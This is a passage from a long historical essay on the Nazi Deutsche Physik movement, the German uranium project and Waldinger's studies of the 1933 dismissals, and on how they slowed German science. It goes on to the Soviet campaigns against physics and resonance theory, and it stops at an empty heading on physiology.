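Heisenberg appealed by letter to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and said he would resign if the government shared this view. His mother, who knew Himmler's mother, helped deliver the letter. The SS investigated him for about a year, with microphones in his house and spies in his lectures, and concluded that he was an apolitical but patriotic scholar. In July 1938 Himmler wrote that he disapproved of the article and had forbidden further attacks. He advised Heisenberg to separate scientific results from the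 politics of the scientist when he lectured, meaning he should teach relativity without praising Einstein. Himmler told the head of the Gestapo that "we cannot afford to lose this man or have him killed", because Heisenberg could train the next generation.

Heisenberg still did not get the chair, because party officials had opposed him in public and would not back down. In December 1939 it went to Wilhelm Müller, a specialist in engineering mechanics who had never published in a physics journal. Müller made Ludwig Glaser his assistant. Glaser, who had written the porcelain thesis, was such an extreme racist that the authorities later moved him to Poland and then to Prague.

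Kaiser (2020), in *Physics under Hitler*, dates the movement's decline to soon after the affair and attributes it to nuclear physics, which made physicists useful to the regime. The dates only partly fit this explanation, because Stark lost control of the Research Foundation two years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and Himmler cleared Heisenberg five months before it. Walker's broader explanation, that leading Nazis came to care more about useful science than about ideological purity, also covers these earlier events. The Munich appointment came a year after the discovery, when the army had already recruited Heisenberg to work on uranium, so one part of the state rejected him in the same autumn that another depended on him.

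### The movement gives ground

On 15 November 1940 the two sides met in Munich for a debate that physicists later nicknamed the "religious disputation". Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a physicist who held office in the Nazi lecturers' league, arranged it. Müller and several of Lenard's followers attended, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, was among those who spoke for modern physics.

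The two sides finally agreed on a short list of statements. They accepted theoretical physics, with all its mathematical tools, as a necessary part of physics, and the facts summed up in special relativity as established, although these needed further testing on a cosmic scale. They described four-dimensional space-time as a useful mathematical device but not a new idea of space and time. They also agreed that quantum mechanics was the only known means of calculating what happens in atoms, though a deeper understanding was desirable. The modern side rejected any link between relativity and philosophical relativism. Lenard's followers had conceded nearly everything a working physicist needed, and a second meeting in the Tyrol in 1942 did not reverse those concessions.

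In June 1940 younger party members on the German Physical Society's committee proposed Abraham Esau, an influential Nazi physicist, as chairman, but the older members chose Carl Ramsauer, who ran research at the electrical firm AEG. Ramsauer made Finkelnburg his deputy as a reward for speaking up for theoretical physics, and because he wanted a moderate party member to deal with the extreme ones.

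Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, had already written to Himmler on Heisenberg's behalf and appealed to Hermann Göring. Ramsauer followed Prandtl's example with a 1942 memorandum to the education minister. He described American physicists as a large, carefree generation who worked well together, and presented theory as a field in which Germany could still compete with them.

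Both men made concessions to win a hearing. Prandtl told Himmler that Einstein was a first-class physicist but insufferable as a person, and he disparaged lesser Jewish researchers. Ramsauer endorsed what he called "the justified struggle against the Jew Einstein" and objected only that it had spread to all modern theory. Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics* (2024), a review of Mark Walker's latest book, credits the movement's final defeat to this argument that one could use Einstein's physics and deplore his politics. In 1943 Heisenberg published a version of it in the movement's own journal. He wrote that others would have developed relativity without Einstein, just as others would have discovered America without Columbus, and that critics of the theory should now offer experiments instead of pamphlets.

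### The uranium project

The fullest documents on the project come from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Soviet forces took them in 1945, and copies returned from Russia in 2004. Walker (2005) uses them in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* ("A weapons forge?") to follow the work almost month by month.

The army's weapons office took over the institute soon after the war began in September 1939. Its director, the Dutch physicist Peter Debye, refused to become a German citizen and left for the United States, so the army put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Diebner's assistant suggested recruiting Heisenberg. In two secret reports that winter, Heisenberg showed that a reactor would work with ordinary uranium and a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. He thought heavy water or very pure graphite would work as the moderator. He also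 wrote that nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, would be an explosive many times stronger than any known. In July 1940 Weizsäcker worked out that a running reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, which could be used as an explosive and would be easier to separate than uranium-235.

These reports depended on the physics that Lenard wanted to eliminate. Heisenberg built on a theory of fission by Niels Bohr, whose mother was Jewish, and on experiments by French, American and exiled scientists. Army physicists read, summarised and circulated the reports. Unlike Soviet computer specialists, who hid cybernetics behind approved phrases, the project's scientists did not have to disguise quantum theory.

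The German project's choice of moderator is a well-known mistake. Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Wilhelm Hanle showed that impurities had spoiled the result and wrote to the army. The army accepted his correction but judged that purifying graphite would cost too much, so it chose heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The plant never delivered enough, even before Allied commandos and bombers attacked it. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used purified graphite and had a working reactor in December 1942.

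On 5 December 1941, with the German advance stalled in the Russian winter, the army asked the institute directors when they could deliver a weapon. A report in February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need roughly 10 to 100 kilograms of nuclear explosive, which turned out to be the right range. The army concluded that neither side could win this war with nuclear weapons and made the key decision to hand the project to a civilian research council. Heisenberg became head of the Berlin institute, and the party chancellery raised no objection to him in October.

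In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a reactor might one day lead to explosives millions of times stronger than existing ones, but that the scientists still lacked heavy water and had much work to do. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he offered the physicists a million marks or more and found that they could not use it. When he asked again that autumn, they told him not to expect a bomb for three or four years.

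By the usual estimate, Germany spent about 8 million marks, or about 2 million dollars, on uranium work. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In March 1944 the Berlin institute had a staff of 55, including 18 physicists. Other German groups also worked on uranium, but nobody in Germany built a factory to separate uranium-235 or a reactor to make plutonium.

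The groups also competed for scarce material. Diebner moved to an army test site, where he hung cubes of uranium in heavy water and got better results than Heisenberg did with flat plates. Karl-Heinz Höcker, the theorist who analysed both, recommended abandoning the plates, but Heisenberg kept using them into 1944. The last experiment, in a cellar at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, used Diebner's cubes and nearly enough material to sustain a chain reaction.

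In his 2005 paper, Walker also accepts the historian Rainer Karlsch's claim that Diebner's group tested a small nuclear device in the last months of the war. The claim is probably wrong, because in 2006 Germany's national standards institute analysed soil from the supposed test site and found no sign of a nuclear explosion.

### Whether the doctrine cost Germany the bomb

The best evidence for the popular claim that Deutsche Physik held back the German uranium project is a passage in Speer's memoirs. Speer recalled that Hitler admired Lenard and sometimes called nuclear physics "Jewish physics" at meals, which made the education minister more hesitant to support it. His account of Hitler's talk is plausible, but he wrote it more than twenty years later. He attributed his own decision to abandon the bomb to the physicists' timetable instead. In addition, the army controlled the project for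 its first two years, not the education ministry.

In *Alsos* (1947), Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-American physicist who led the Allied search for the German bomb, blamed the project's failure on Nazi interference in science, along with complacency and scientific blunders. Paul Lawrence Rose (1998) likewise blamed Heisenberg's arrogance and poor grasp of bomb physics. Walker rejects this explanation because the documents show that the Germans understood both routes to a bomb. He also rejects the claim, popularized by Robert Jungk and Thomas Powers, that Heisenberg held back on purpose. Walker finds that Heisenberg never delayed the work, though he stopped promoting it as a weapon as the war turned against Germany. Walker thinks officials judged sensibly in 1942, given the resources Germany could spare.

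In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's 2024 book, Reed (2025) gives ideology more weight than Walker does. Reed writes that politics, ideology and personal animosity sank "what could have been a technically more successful programme", though he thinks a bomb was always a remote prospect. He also disputes Walker's claim that nobody in Britain or America understood bomb physics much better than Heisenberg by the summer of 1942. British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with critical mass, yield, triggering and premature detonation.

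Reed seems right about the physics. When the interned German scientists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it was a uranium bomb. But better theory would probably not have changed the 1942 decision, because the army's report already had the right range for the mass of explosive needed, and the hard part was producing it. The animosity in the documents is also mostly about rank and materials. Heisenberg's rivals, Diebner and Esau, wanted his uranium and heavy water and did not object to his theory.

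The American timetable is the strongest argument against the popular claim that Deutsche Physik kept Germany from building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a thousand times the money and factories that no enemy could bomb, yet it tested its first weapon in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. To have a bomb in time, Germany would have had to work faster than the Americans with far less. It would almost certainly have failed even if Lenard and Stark had never campaigned against modern physics.

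Deutsche Physik might have delayed a German reactor, but probably by months at most. The postwar wait cannot show how long the delay was, because the Allies barred West Germany from building reactors until 1955. The first reactor of German design started up in Karlsruhe in 1961.

### What the doctrine itself did

The dismissals that began in 1933 removed far more talent than Deutsche Physik did, and they would have happened without it, because the civil service law behind them applied to every subject. The effects of Deutsche Physik were smaller and more local.

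The movement won few chairs, but one was Sommerfeld's in Munich, the most important in theoretical physics. Sommerfeld went on teaching while the dispute over his successor lasted, so students there lost modern theory only for the five and a half years between Müller's arrival and the end of the war. Earlier, in Heidelberg, Bothe had succeeded Lenard, whose colleagues made Bothe so miserable that he moved to a Kaiser Wilhelm institute in the same city. The university's students lost a good teacher, but German research lost very little, because Bothe became one of the leading physicists in the uranium project. Elsewhere, professors went on teaching relativity and quantum theory, though many took care not to praise Einstein.

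The movement also took up physicists' time, and grants for theory stopped for about two years. Heisenberg spent much of 1936 to 1938 defending himself and came close to a breakdown, and he was still pressing in 1943 to have his reply published. Prandtl, Ramsauer and Finkelnburg spent months on letters, meetings and memoranda. Some of this effort won them patrons, who expected military research in return.

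The effect on recruitment into physics is the hardest to judge, because Ramsauer's memorandum does not separate the attacks on theory from other reasons young people avoided academic physics. The army certainly removed young theorists. Weizsäcker's students Höcker and Paul Müller did most of the project's theoretical work until the army drafted them in 1941. Höcker came back to Berlin, but Müller died in Russia.

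## Natural experiments: the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany

The dismissals did much more harm to German science than Deutsche Physik did. Economists can estimate how much because the losses were so uneven. At Heidelberg, the government removed 60 per cent of the mathematicians, almost 10 per cent of the chemists and none of the physicists. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many people with departments that lost few or none. He also studied the students and colleagues left behind and, with co-authors, the exiles. There are no firmer estimates of the damage from a state attack on science, but these mostly count published papers.

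### The law of April 1933

The regime enacted its civil service law on 7 April 1933, just over two months after Hitler became chancellor. Professors were civil servants, so universities had to dismiss anyone with a Jewish grandparent and anyone the regime considered politically unreliable, including every member of the Communist Party. At first the law exempted Jewish staff who had been in post since 1914, fought in the First World War or lost a close relative in it. The government withdrew these exemptions in 1935 and extended the law to Austrian universities in 1938.

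More than 1,000 academics lost their posts. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at around a fifth of all academics in Germany by 1939. Most were of Jewish descent, including 87 per cent of the dismissed chemists and 79 per cent of the dismissed mathematicians, and the rest were dismissed for political reasons. In 1933 alone, 18 of Göttingen's mathematicians left or were forced out, according to Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler's Germany* (2017). In a story that mathematicians tell in several versions, the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked David Hilbert how mathematics was doing in Göttingen, and Hilbert answered that there was none left. Hilbert had made the university the world centre of the subject.

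Waldinger counted the losses in three subjects at German and Austrian universities from 1933 to 1940.

| Subject | Scientists dismissed | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

In physics, papers by dismissed scientists received between five and six times as many citations each as papers by those who kept their posts. In chemistry, the two groups' papers were cited about equally. The 64 per cent is based on citations up to the time of Waldinger's research, so it includes those that work by Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger gained after 1933. A German official in 1933 could not have known the full figure, but he could have known that the dismissed scientists were unusually good, since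 11 of them had won Nobel Prizes or would go on to win them.

Other counts are higher than Waldinger's. According to the Minnesota Daily, the historian Ute Deichmann found that 25 per cent of chemists and 13 per cent of biologists emigrated or lost their posts. Part of the difference is probably that Waldinger left out the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes because they were not universities.

### How the comparison works

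Waldinger took the names of all physicists, chemists and mathematicians from a German directory of scholars for 1926, 1931, 1940, 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980. That gave him 5,716 scientists in 105 departments at 35 universities. He measured each department's output by adding up the papers its scientists published in leading journals over the five years around each date. Chemists publish more than mathematicians, so he rescaled the figures within each subject and expressed them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments differ.

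He used a second shock for comparison. Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings between 1941 and 1945, and he collected reports of the damage from university archives. In simplified form, his equation for department *d* in year *t* is:

Output(*d*, *t*) = D(*d*) + Y(*t*) + a(*t*) × Dismissed(*d*) + b(*t*) × Destroyed(*d*) + error

D(*d*) is a fixed number for each department that accounts for its permanent differences from other departments, such as an old reputation. Y(*t*) is a fixed number for each year that accounts for whatever affected all departments alike, such as the war. Dismissed(*d*) is the number of scientists the department lost, and Destroyed(*d*) is the percentage of its buildings that bombs destroyed. The main estimates are a(*t*), the change in output since 1931 for each scientist lost, and b(*t*), the change since 1940 for each per cent of buildings destroyed.

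An invented example shows what a(*t*) measures. Suppose department A lost two scientists to the dismissals, and its output rose from 20 papers around 1931 to 22 around 1950. Department B lost nobody, and its output rose from 10 to 18. A grew by 2 papers and B by 8, so A's growth fell 6 papers short of B's. That is a loss of 3 papers for each scientist dismissed, even though A published more around 1950 than before the dismissals.

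The method assumes that, without the dismissals, the affected departments would have changed in the same way as the others. They did so between 1926 and 1931, so they were not already in decline when the Nazis took power, but this check is weak because it uses only two dates. The assumption is easier to accept for the bombing, because no Allied directive named universities as targets and bombing was inaccurate. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities.

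### What the departments lost

The average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so losing 10 per cent of its staff meant losing roughly one person. That loss cut the department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile if output followed a bell curve. Losing 10 per cent of the buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations.

The effects of the two kinds of loss differed even more over time. By 1961 the bombed departments were publishing about as much as those that had not been bombed, and by 1970 slightly more, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better equipment. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end, 47 years after the law.

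These estimates hardly changed between Waldinger's 2012 and 2013 working papers and his 2016 article. The effect of dismissals went from 0.21 to 0.2, the effect of bombing stayed at 0.05, and the totals of missing papers stayed the same. In the 2012 draft, he repeated the calculation without Austria or East Germany, and adjusted for factors such as the postwar occupation zones, nearby arms factories and distance to the Iron Curtain. The result for dismissals held each time.

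The popular summary, that people mattered four times as much as buildings, is less secure. Some archives described bomb damage only in words, which Waldinger had to convert into percentages, and errors in such conversions make an effect look smaller than it was. When he corrected for them using a separate set of damage figures, losing 10 per cent of buildings lowered research output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961. On those figures, the immediate loss from dismissals was about one and a half times the loss from bombing. Bombed departments took until 1970 to recover, but the long-run contrast with dismissals remains.

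The damage depended heavily on the quality of the scientists lost. Losing one in the top 5 per cent, ranked by citations to earlier work, lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run. Measured by citations, the effect was largest and most lasting in mathematics and smallest in chemistry. This fits the table above, since the dismissed mathematicians and physicists had stood out from their colleagues much more than the dismissed chemists had. Surprisingly, bombing did not hurt chemists more than mathematicians, even though chemists need laboratories. But the sample for each subject is small, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

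### The missing papers

From these estimates, Waldinger calculated that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or 33.5 per cent of what they would otherwise have published. The dismissed scientists published 1,181 papers in those journals over the same period.

The affected departments produced about a third fewer papers than they would have without the dismissals, whereas losing only the exiles' own work would have reduced their output by about 4 per cent. The exiles' papers account for only about 12 per cent of the loss. The rest, almost 8,400 papers, are ones that other people in those departments would have written. The pattern is similar for citations, with the exiles' papers accounting for 32,369 of the 191,920 lost. Exile interrupted many careers, so the dismissed scientists would probably have written more at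 home than they did abroad. Even if their output had been twice as large, it would explain only a quarter of the missing papers.

Bombing reduced the affected departments' output by 1,028 papers, or 5.7 per cent, between 1944 and 1980. Waldinger concludes that the dismissals contributed about nine times as much to the decline of German science as bombing did. That ratio compares the total damage from two events of different size and length, so it doesn't show the relative effect of losing one scientist or one laboratory.

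The figure of 9,576 is better given as roughly ten thousand, because Waldinger observed the departments at only seven dates and his estimates of the damage per dismissed scientist range from 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations.

If a department's output would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year, a shortfall of a third put it about ten years behind. The lag would be seven years at 6 per cent growth and about twenty at 2 per cent. These estimates cover only papers from the departments that lost people. Those departments show no sign of having caught up by 1980, which makes this the clearest measured case of a lag that did not close.

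### Why the departments did not recover

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed every scientist at the German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones in the same department, had no effect on the output of those who stayed. The study ends five years after the main dismissals, so it can't rule out a slower decline. It also covers only colleagues in the same place, and a physicist in 1930 could exchange ideas with people in other cities by letter or at conferences.

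The dismissals harmed the careers of the professors' doctoral students. The government dismissed about 18 per cent of mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, and *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compares doctoral students in the mathematics departments that lost professors with students in those that did not. It finds that a rise of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and added 6.3 citations over the student's career.

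The damage to students doesn't by itself explain why particular departments stayed weak, because they could still have hired professors trained elsewhere. Waldinger found that the affected departments hired weaker scientists from then on, especially where they had lost stars. Shrinking staff numbers explained only some of the fall in output. In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, he said that after a department loses its superstars "the quality of hires collapses and does not recover." (Clarivate owns the database from which he took his citation counts.) He suggested that the department may no longer recognise good candidates, or that good candidates may no longer want to come.

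The timing of the vacancies may be a third reason. A department that lost four professors in 1933 had to replace them while party officials were influencing appointments, as they did when Wilhelm Müller got Sommerfeld's chair in Munich. Someone appointed at 35 in 1936 could have stayed until about 1970 and voted on every appointment until then. Departments with no vacancies in the 1930s made fewer such appointments. If this mattered, part of the measured effect comes from the replacements rather than the departures. Lysenko's followers similarly held back Soviet biology by keeping their posts after 1964.

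### Who got out

Hundreds of German scientists and other intellectuals fled to Britain, the United States and dozens of other countries, according to Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany*. They included Fritz Haber, who had helped develop Germany's chemical weapons in the First World War. Becker and colleagues reconstructed the lives of every academic of Jewish origin in Germany and found that 94 per cent escaped the Holocaust, a far higher share than of German Jews overall.

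Whether academics emigrated depended largely on whom they had worked with. Richard Courant, who had led mathematics at Göttingen, left in 1933 and spent a year in Cambridge before moving to New York University. He found Fritz John, a younger colleague from Göttingen, a temporary post in Cambridge and then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York. Courant received dozens of letters asking for help.

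Becker et al. counted, for each academic, the Jewish colleagues in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 who had emigrated by the start of 1935. Academics with ten more such colleagues were 5 percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939. This comparison alone could mislead, because sought-after scholars who moved around a lot had more contacts and would have found jobs abroad anyway. But the 1933 law dismissed some people at once and exempted others until 1935, for reasons such as war service that had little to do with their colleagues' prospects. When Becker et al. used only the variation that came from colleagues' early dismissal, they got nearly the same result.

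Dismissed academics whose former colleagues had gone to the United States or Britain were more likely to go there and less likely to go elsewhere. Recent colleagues helped about twice as much as earlier ones. Contacts mattered more in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, where foreign universities could more easily judge a stranger's work. Relatives who had already left helped somewhat less than colleagues did, and other Jewish emigrants from the same city made no difference. A country that took in a few expelled scientists early was therefore likely to receive their colleagues as well.

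### What the exiles did for the United States

In 1942 Raymond Fosdick, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote that Hitler could hardly have done better if he had set out to make America the world's great centre of mathematics. Exiled physicists were also important to the Manhattan Project, so Germany's expulsions helped its enemy build the atomic bomb, which Germany failed to build.

The best measurement of the exiles' effect comes from chemistry. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patents in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the exiles' fields.

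Chemists may have found American jobs because they worked in fields that were already growing there, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which all the dismissed German chemists had worked before 1933. American demand in the 1930s could not have shaped those fields, and the increase was still substantial. They also found that the exiles drew new researchers into their fields, while inventors already working there did not become more productive.

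Waldinger found that established professors in Germany did not become less productive when their colleagues left, just as established American inventors did not become more productive when the exiles arrived. In both countries the change came through people who entered the field afterwards. This explains why the loss appears so slowly, and how removing about one scientist in six could depress a department's work for half a century.

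Moser and colleagues did not estimate how much of Germany's loss the United States gained. The studies count different things, papers in German departments and patents in American chemistry, so comparing them cannot show whether the world as a whole had less science. For a government concerned with national capability, the transfer made the damage worse because a rival gained the use of the knowledge.

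### What the comparison misses

The total of 9,576 papers comes from comparing departments, so the loss to Germany as a whole could have been larger or smaller. The year term in the equation absorbs any harm common to all departments, such as the drafting of students or the end of foreign visits, which would make Waldinger's total too low. But if a good young physicist turned down Göttingen in 1955 for a department that had lost nobody, the comparison would count both Göttingen's loss and the other department's gain. The gap would be twice the number of papers involved, although Germany lost nothing, and the total would be too high. Nobody has worked out which error is larger.

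Exceptional departments also tend to drift back toward the average. Göttingen around 1930 had a concentration of talent that few universities keep for fifty years under any government. If the dismissals fell mostly on such places, some of their decline up to 1980 would have happened anyway. None of the extra checks in the 2012 draft deals directly with this. It is a bigger concern for the large estimates for stars than for the average effect, and for 1980 than for 1940, when departments had had only seven years to drift.

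The German studies do not show what happens when a state bans ideas. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2008) covers physics, chemistry and mathematics partly because Nazi ideology interfered much more with other subjects. Physicists who kept their posts could still use quantum theory, whereas Soviet geneticists lost their textbooks and laboratory stocks along with their posts. The 0.2 figure therefore does not apply to Soviet genetics. The loss for each person dismissed was presumably greater there, but how much greater cannot be estimated from the German data.

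Papers also don't fully measure national capability. West Germany rebuilt one of the world's largest chemical industries within about two decades of the war, although its universities had lost one chemist in seven. Companies could license foreign processes and train their own staff, and chemistry was the field in which the dismissed scientists had stood out least from their colleagues. The expulsions probably did more harm to Germany's leading position in mathematics and theoretical physics than to its manufacturing.

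### Present-day comparisons

The war in Ukraine is doing several of these kinds of damage at once. Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10 per cent fewer papers, that about 5 per cent of the most prolific ones now gave a foreign affiliation, and that 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. Joint work with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40 per cent. If German experience is any guide, the loss of the most prolific scientists is the most worrying of these changes, unless they return. Many may, since their own government did not expel them.

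Since 2025 commentators have also compared the Trump administration's cuts to American science with the attacks on science under Hitler and Stalin. Crease (2025), in *Can we compare Donald Trump’s health chief to Soviet science boss*, compares the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, with Lysenko. Kennedy fired all 17 members of a federal vaccine advisory committee, cancelled nearly $500 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines and had official statements on autism rewritten to match his views. Crease grants that Stalin killed and imprisoned his opponents, while the American government fires them or stops their funding, and that American voters elected Trump. (He also dates Lysenko's loss of influence to before Stalin's death, more than a decade too early.) People who support a smaller federal role can answer that a government which stops paying for research has not banned it. The National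 Association of Scholars' *Rescuing Science* calls the postwar system, in which the state is the main funder of basic research, a "radical experiment". The German evidence partly supports both sides. The 1933 law permanently removed between 14 and 19 per cent of the scientists in three fields, mostly because of their ancestry, which is far more drastic than cancelling grants. Losing money looks more like losing buildings, from which departments recovered in 15 to 25 years. But universities that lose their best people, or spend several years hiring weaker ones, could fall behind for decades, and doctoral students would feel it first. Waldinger told Clarivate, with Trump's first term, Brexit and the dismissal of academics in Turkey in mind, that his results apply today "at least qualitatively". That seems about right. Comparing the cuts with 1933 exaggerates what the government has done to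 scientists, but the lasting harm will depend on how many leading researchers emigrate and who replaces them.

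## Comparison between fields: which ones the state spared

Waldinger compared departments within the same subjects, which doesn't do much to explain why a government attacks one subject and protects another. Historians study that question by comparing whole fields under one government, which holds the political system constant. Stalin's last years are the best case for this, because between 1948 and 1951 his officials banned genetics, prepared to denounce leading physicists, attacked a theory in chemistry and a school of physiology, and mostly left mathematicians alone. The fields also differed in cost, age and closeness to farming, so historians can use the comparison to test explanations of why some were spared, but not to measure the delays that suppression caused.

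### The physics meeting of 1949

After the war Soviet physicists were divided more by employer than by theory. Professors at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences for having better institutes and controlling the journals. In 1944 the university's physicists refused to give the theorist Igor Tamm back the chair he had founded. In *President of Stalin's Academy*, Kojevnikov (1996) uses archives to show how the August 1948 session gave the professors a chance to attack.

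In November 1948 Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, drafted a request for a conference on idealism in physics teaching. "Idealism" meant denying that matter exists independently of the mind. Vavilov added the Academy's physicists to the participants because Lysenko had won partly by keeping the Academy out. The party's Secretariat scheduled the conference for 21–26 March 1949.

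The organising committee held 41 sessions in three months to vet the speeches. The university's side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as much. After *Pravda* denounced "cosmopolitan" theatre critics on 28 January, speakers began attacking leading academicians, most of them Jewish. By mid-March the committee had reserved a hall for 600 people and drafted a resolution accusing Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of servility to the West, Petr Kapitza of cosmopolitanism, and Iakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov of spreading idealism.

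The draft did not ban any theory, and Kojevnikov finds that nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. He thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* instead repeats the usual account, in which the conference was to reject relativity and quantum mechanics outright.

The conference never opened. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed moving it to 10 May. A week later Dmitrii Shepilov, the head of party propaganda, advised the Secretariat to postpone the meeting because of poor preparation, without naming a new date. The Secretariat agreed, and in October an official filed the papers with a note that it had cancelled the meeting.

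### Whether the bomb saved physics

According to physicists' folklore, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, warned Lavrentii Beria, the Politburo member in charge of it, that the country couldn't build a bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics. The physicist Ludwik Kowalski posted one version to an internet list for physics teachers. He got it from the Russian physicist Eduard Kruglyakov, who got it from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin. In this version, Beria proposed the purge to Kurchatov and then reported his answer to Stalin. The idea that the bomb protected physicists is older than the cancellation. Time reported in late 1948 that physicists had been left alone because of the bomb until critics turned on them too.

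Kojevnikov found no document to support the story. He adds that nobody could tell a Soviet leader that true philosophy harmed true physics, and that Kurchatov had not yet proved he could build a bomb (the first test came in August 1949). He suspects a quiet intrigue in which Vavilov took part. At the meeting where the conference was postponed, Vavilov proposed making the committee's chairman, Aleksandr Topchiev, a full member of the Academy. Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological Pressure on Science in the Soviet Union*, also reports that no document explains the cancellation.

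On the other side, Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the bomb project to resist ideological pressure and so saved their field from the fate of biology. The best-documented example began in June 1952, when the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov attacked Einstein's theory in a naval newspaper. A group of leading physicists wrote secretly to Beria. The main philosophical journal then printed a reply by the theorist Vladimir Fock on "ignorant criticism", and Maksimov published almost nothing of note again.

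The bomb clearly protected physicists by 1952. The evidence that it did so in March 1949 is much weaker, though a telephone call from Beria would have left no file. There is some indirect support for the story, because the committee's critics spared everyone who worked on the bomb.

### Splitting a theory in two

Physicists also protected themselves by separating a theory's "objective content" from its philosophical interpretation, much as computer specialists kept computers apart from cybernetics. Lenin had set the precedent in a 1909 book on philosophy, which left the special problems of physics to experts. Vavilov, who often quoted Lenin, used physical arguments to defend modern physics as true and separate philosophical arguments to defend it as compatible with Marxism. Himmler had advised Heisenberg to make a similar separation in 1938.

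The first edition of Dmitrii Blokhintsev's quantum mechanics textbook followed Heisenberg, who held that the wave function (the mathematical description of a quantum system) expresses what an observer knows. In 1949 Blokhintsev rejected that view as idealist and wrote that the wave function describes large collections of particles, regardless of what anyone knows about them. Students still learned the same equations and got the same predictions.

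The boundary between content and philosophy could move, however. Critics rejected models of a finite universe as bad philosophy, although the models followed from relativity. Markov defended Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1947 with Vavilov's encouragement, and in 1949 the journal that had published him declared him wrong. Geneticists could hardly defend their field by separating its content from its philosophy, because Lysenko denied that genes existed and had a rival theory of heredity. Neither the Soviet critics of physics nor Lenard and Stark had a replacement for quantum mechanics.

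### Resonance theory

Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, and chemists can draw its alternating single and double bonds in two main ways. The real molecule matches neither drawing. In the 1930s the American chemist Linus Pauling treated it mathematically as a combination of several such structures, and explained its stability by how much less energy it has than the most stable single structure would. He called this "resonance". In 1949 two Moscow University chemists, Vladimir Tatevskii and Mikhail Shakhparonov, objected that a theory built on fictitious structures was about ideas in the chemist's mind. They called it "Machist", after the physicist Ernst Mach, whom Lenin had attacked.

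The Academy held a conference on resonance theory in Moscow on 11–14 June 1951. Pechenkin (1995), in *The 1949-1951 Anti-Resonance Campaign in Soviet Science*, compares it to a religious rite. Many of the academicians who forwarded the official report to the conference had not read it. Forty-three people spoke, nobody defended the theory, and its two main Soviet supporters, Iakov Syrkin and Mirra Diatkina, recanted. The American historian Loren Graham thinks discontented chemists began the campaign, as Lysenko had begun his. Pechenkin replies that Yuri Zhdanov, the party's science official, and several chemists, one of them Zhdanov's relative, started it at about the same time.

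The campaign did little damage to careers. Aleksandr Nesmeianov, the main target of the chemist G. V. Chelintsev's earlier attacks on resonance, became president of the Academy that same year. Syrkin had to leave the Karpov Institute and stop lecturing at Moscow University in 1952, but *Yakov Syrkin* (Plotkin, Dorokhov and Flid, 2019) records that he kept his chair at another Moscow institute throughout, joined an Academy institute in 1957 and became a full academician in 1964. Western scientists soon heard of the affair. *Political Resonance* (1952), in Physics Today, reported it under a heading about the denial of "a Theory and a Passport", because the American government had refused Pauling a passport that year.

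Teaching suffered more than research. Colleges withdrew Syrkin and Diatkina's textbook and the translations of Pauling's book, and students learned theories of the chemical bond that predated quantum mechanics. Charles Coulson's *Valence*, a standard British introduction published in 1951, came out in Russian in 1965. Pechenkin dates the recovery of teaching to the early 1960s, so students were about ten years behind. Soviet research was already behind in one respect, because neither side in the dispute was comfortable with the more exact molecular calculations that Americans were then developing. But in 1973 two Soviet chemists predicted a stable molecule of 60 carbon atoms, 12 years before British and American chemists found it.

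### Physiology

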